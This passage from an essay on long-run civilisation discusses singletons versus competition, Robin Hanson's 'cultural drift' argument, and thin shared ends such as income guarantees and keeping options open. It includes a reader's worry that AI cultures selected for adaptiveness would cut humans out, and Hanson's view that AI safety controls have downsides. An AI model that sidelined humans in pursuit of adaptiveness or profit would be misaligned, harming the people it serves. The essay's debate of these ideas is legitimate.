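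Bostrom's partial reply is that a good singleton need not be a rigid bureaucracy and could maintain many different societies that learn from one another's mistakes. This diversity would help against honest errors, but not much against bad rulers, who could abolish it. A stronger reply is that refusing to build a singleton may not prevent one, because a state or company with a decisive technological lead could impose its own. Bostrom suggests that an order agreed beforehand might share the benefits more fairly. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

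How much risk is worth taking to create a singleton depends on how much value competition would otherwise achieve. Suppose that a good singleton would achieve 90 per cent of the value of the best possible future and a bad one would achieve nothing. If unrestrained competition would achieve 40 per cent, creating a singleton is the better bet when its chance of being good is above 44 per cent. If competition would achieve 80 per cent, as Greenblatt guesses it would with locusts left unrestrained, that chance would have to be above 89 per cent. If a bad singleton caused enough suffering to count as minus 50 per cent, the two thresholds would rise to 64 and 93 per cent. So people who fear tyranny equally can disagree about creating a singleton because they expect different outcomes from competition.

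A restrained civilisation might also meet an unrestrained one from another star. Carlsmith accepts that the restrained one could then lose or end up in a costly arms race, but he guesses that life is too rare for them to meet.

### Hanson on cultural drift

The threat to human values discussed so far comes from strong selection, but Hanson now argues that weak selection also corrupts them. In *Our Big Oops*, a February 2025 blog post, he calls this "cultural drift". It occurs when competition no longer corrects changes in a culture's norms, so it is nearly the opposite of the drift towards thriftier lineages.

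In Hanson's account, cultures stay workable if they vary enough and face enough selection to keep up with changes in their norms and surroundings. Three centuries ago there were hundreds of thousands of peasant cultures, which changed slowly and often faced war, famine and disease. When one adopted harmful norms, its neighbours soon replaced it. Since then, most have merged into a few hundred national cultures and then into a single worldwide elite culture. Activists now change norms quickly for reasons that have little to do with survival, and cultures rarely die.

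Hanson applies this to norms and marks of status, which people can't easily change unless those around them change too. He thinks technology and business methods are still evolving well because a single firm can try something new. Hayek similarly thought that rules of conduct prevailed because they produced a more viable order than the rules of competing groups. If that is right, a world with only one order has lost the competition between groups that made its rules work.

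If a singleton ends competition, it removes the selection term from the Price equation but leaves the term for changes within each lineage. Values could therefore keep changing, with nothing to correct them. To protect today's values, the singleton would have to keep them fixed or choose how they develop, and either would take much more control than a ban on fast copying.

Hanson's main evidence is falling fertility, which he expects to shrink the world's population and economy and eventually nearly stop innovation. Meanwhile, small religious groups such as the Amish have been doubling about every twenty years. At that rate, a group would grow about 33,000-fold in three centuries. Hanson expects such groups to take over, grow rich, and then begin to drift themselves. He also blames cultural drift for rising mental illness and excessive spending on schools and medicine, but these could have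 many other causes. Even for fertility, he calls the explanation plausible rather than certain.

*Trying to understand Hanson's Cultural Drift argument* follows the steps but expresses confusion about why Hanson considers the result a problem. In *Our Big Oops*, Hanson answers that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through distant successors needs those successors to exist. This is a good argument for staying viable, but a lineage can be viable without growing fastest. The choir's lineage grows at 8 per cent a period and could last indefinitely while a thriftier one outgrows it. Hanson has shown why a culture needs enough selection to correct fatal mistakes, which is much less than it would take to remove everything unprofitable.

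Hanson's remedies are also unattractive, as he admits. Dividing the world into small, isolated cultures would restore variety but slow innovation. Bringing back poverty, war and disease would restore selection but cause suffering and death. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he is more hopeful about letting capitalism shape the cultures of AI systems, because people seem more willing to accept this for AI than for themselves. Laws that tied AI systems to human culture or protected them from market pressure would prevent this.

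*Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* argues that if regulation let copying push digital minds' wages down to subsistence, groups with bad norms could fail as easily as they did centuries ago, which would provide the extra selection. Hanson concludes that safety controls on these minds might prolong cultural drift for everyone, and he calls this a neglected downside of AI safety work.

A reader of *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* asked why anyone would want AI cultures to become more adaptive, when the obvious adaptation would be to cut humans out. In a separate comment, someone accused Hanson of using "adaptive" to mean several things. A practice can help a culture spread, help its members have children, or help an AI system earn money for its owner, and these often conflict. Companies that demand long hours may prosper while their employees have fewer children. This is a serious objection to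 Hanson's proposal because a market would select AI cultures for profit, and nothing in his argument shows that profitable AI cultures would correct the human norms he worries about.

Hanson has continued to look for alternatives. In October 2026 he warned that civilisations may keep rising and falling unless people find ways to drive adaptation "besides mass death and fragmentation". In *Capitalist ≠ Voluntary*, he proposes measuring how well each group has done after a few centuries, letting markets estimate that result today, and rewarding or punishing the group's leaders as the estimates change. He calls this a long shot. *the end of culture* also considers more competent forms of government that could try to make culture more adaptive.

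These proposals fail the test as clearly as a subsidy for choirs does, because somebody must define adaptive success, measure it, and pay people to pursue it. Preferring adaptive cultures to kind or musical ones is also a preference about ends. In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson describes the wish to protect shared values from competition as a typical forager attitude, and says weak selection has let such attitudes return. That may explain why the wish is common, but it doesn't show that the wish is mistaken.

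### Agreeing on very little

People might avoid most of the dangers of control if they fixed only a thin end, one that nearly everybody accepts and that leaves most questions about the good life open. Protecting everyone now alive is an obvious candidate. A law could guarantee each of them enough land, energy and income to live well. Such a law fails the test because it names an outcome and benefits particular people, but it prescribes almost nothing about how they should live. Even Hayek accepted that a government could help people who couldn't earn some minimum, as long as it did so outside the market.

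In a large enough economy, this guarantee would take a very small share of resources. Ten billion people using ten kilowatts each would need about one part in four trillion of the Sun's output. On Earth, they would need about one part in 1,700 of the sunlight that arrives, which is still a small share, but collecting it could compete with other uses of land. Like a protected endowment, the guarantee would prevent an absolute loss but not a relative one. It would also leave out anyone born or copied later, unless their parents or makers had to provide for them.

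Another thin end is to keep options open. A law might forbid irreversible steps, such as launching probes that nobody can recall, or set aside unclaimed resources until people understand better what to do with them. This seems to favour no view of the good, although it disadvantages anyone who wants to expand at once. Its appeal is that people who disagree now needn't settle their disagreement, and may disagree less later. Assadi suggests that many disputes about values may really be disputes about facts, which better evidence could resolve.

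But competition may change who makes the decision. Suppose that the two lineages in the original example agree to decide on the unclaimed resources after 250 periods. The choir's lineage will have 1 per cent of the votes if votes are allocated by wealth, but half if each lineage keeps an equal vote. An option stays open only if the right to use it doesn't depend on success in the meantime, so the lineages must settle at the start whose votes will count.

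Equal votes wouldn't be enough if competition had also changed what the voters wanted. Assadi suggests that advanced AI systems could store a detailed record of people's values, protect it from error, and reset any system whose goals had shifted. The choir's lineage could then return to the values it began with. But the purpose of waiting was to let people learn, and people who have learned something often reject their earlier views. Whoever could reset them would need a way to tell changes caused by learning from those caused by competition.
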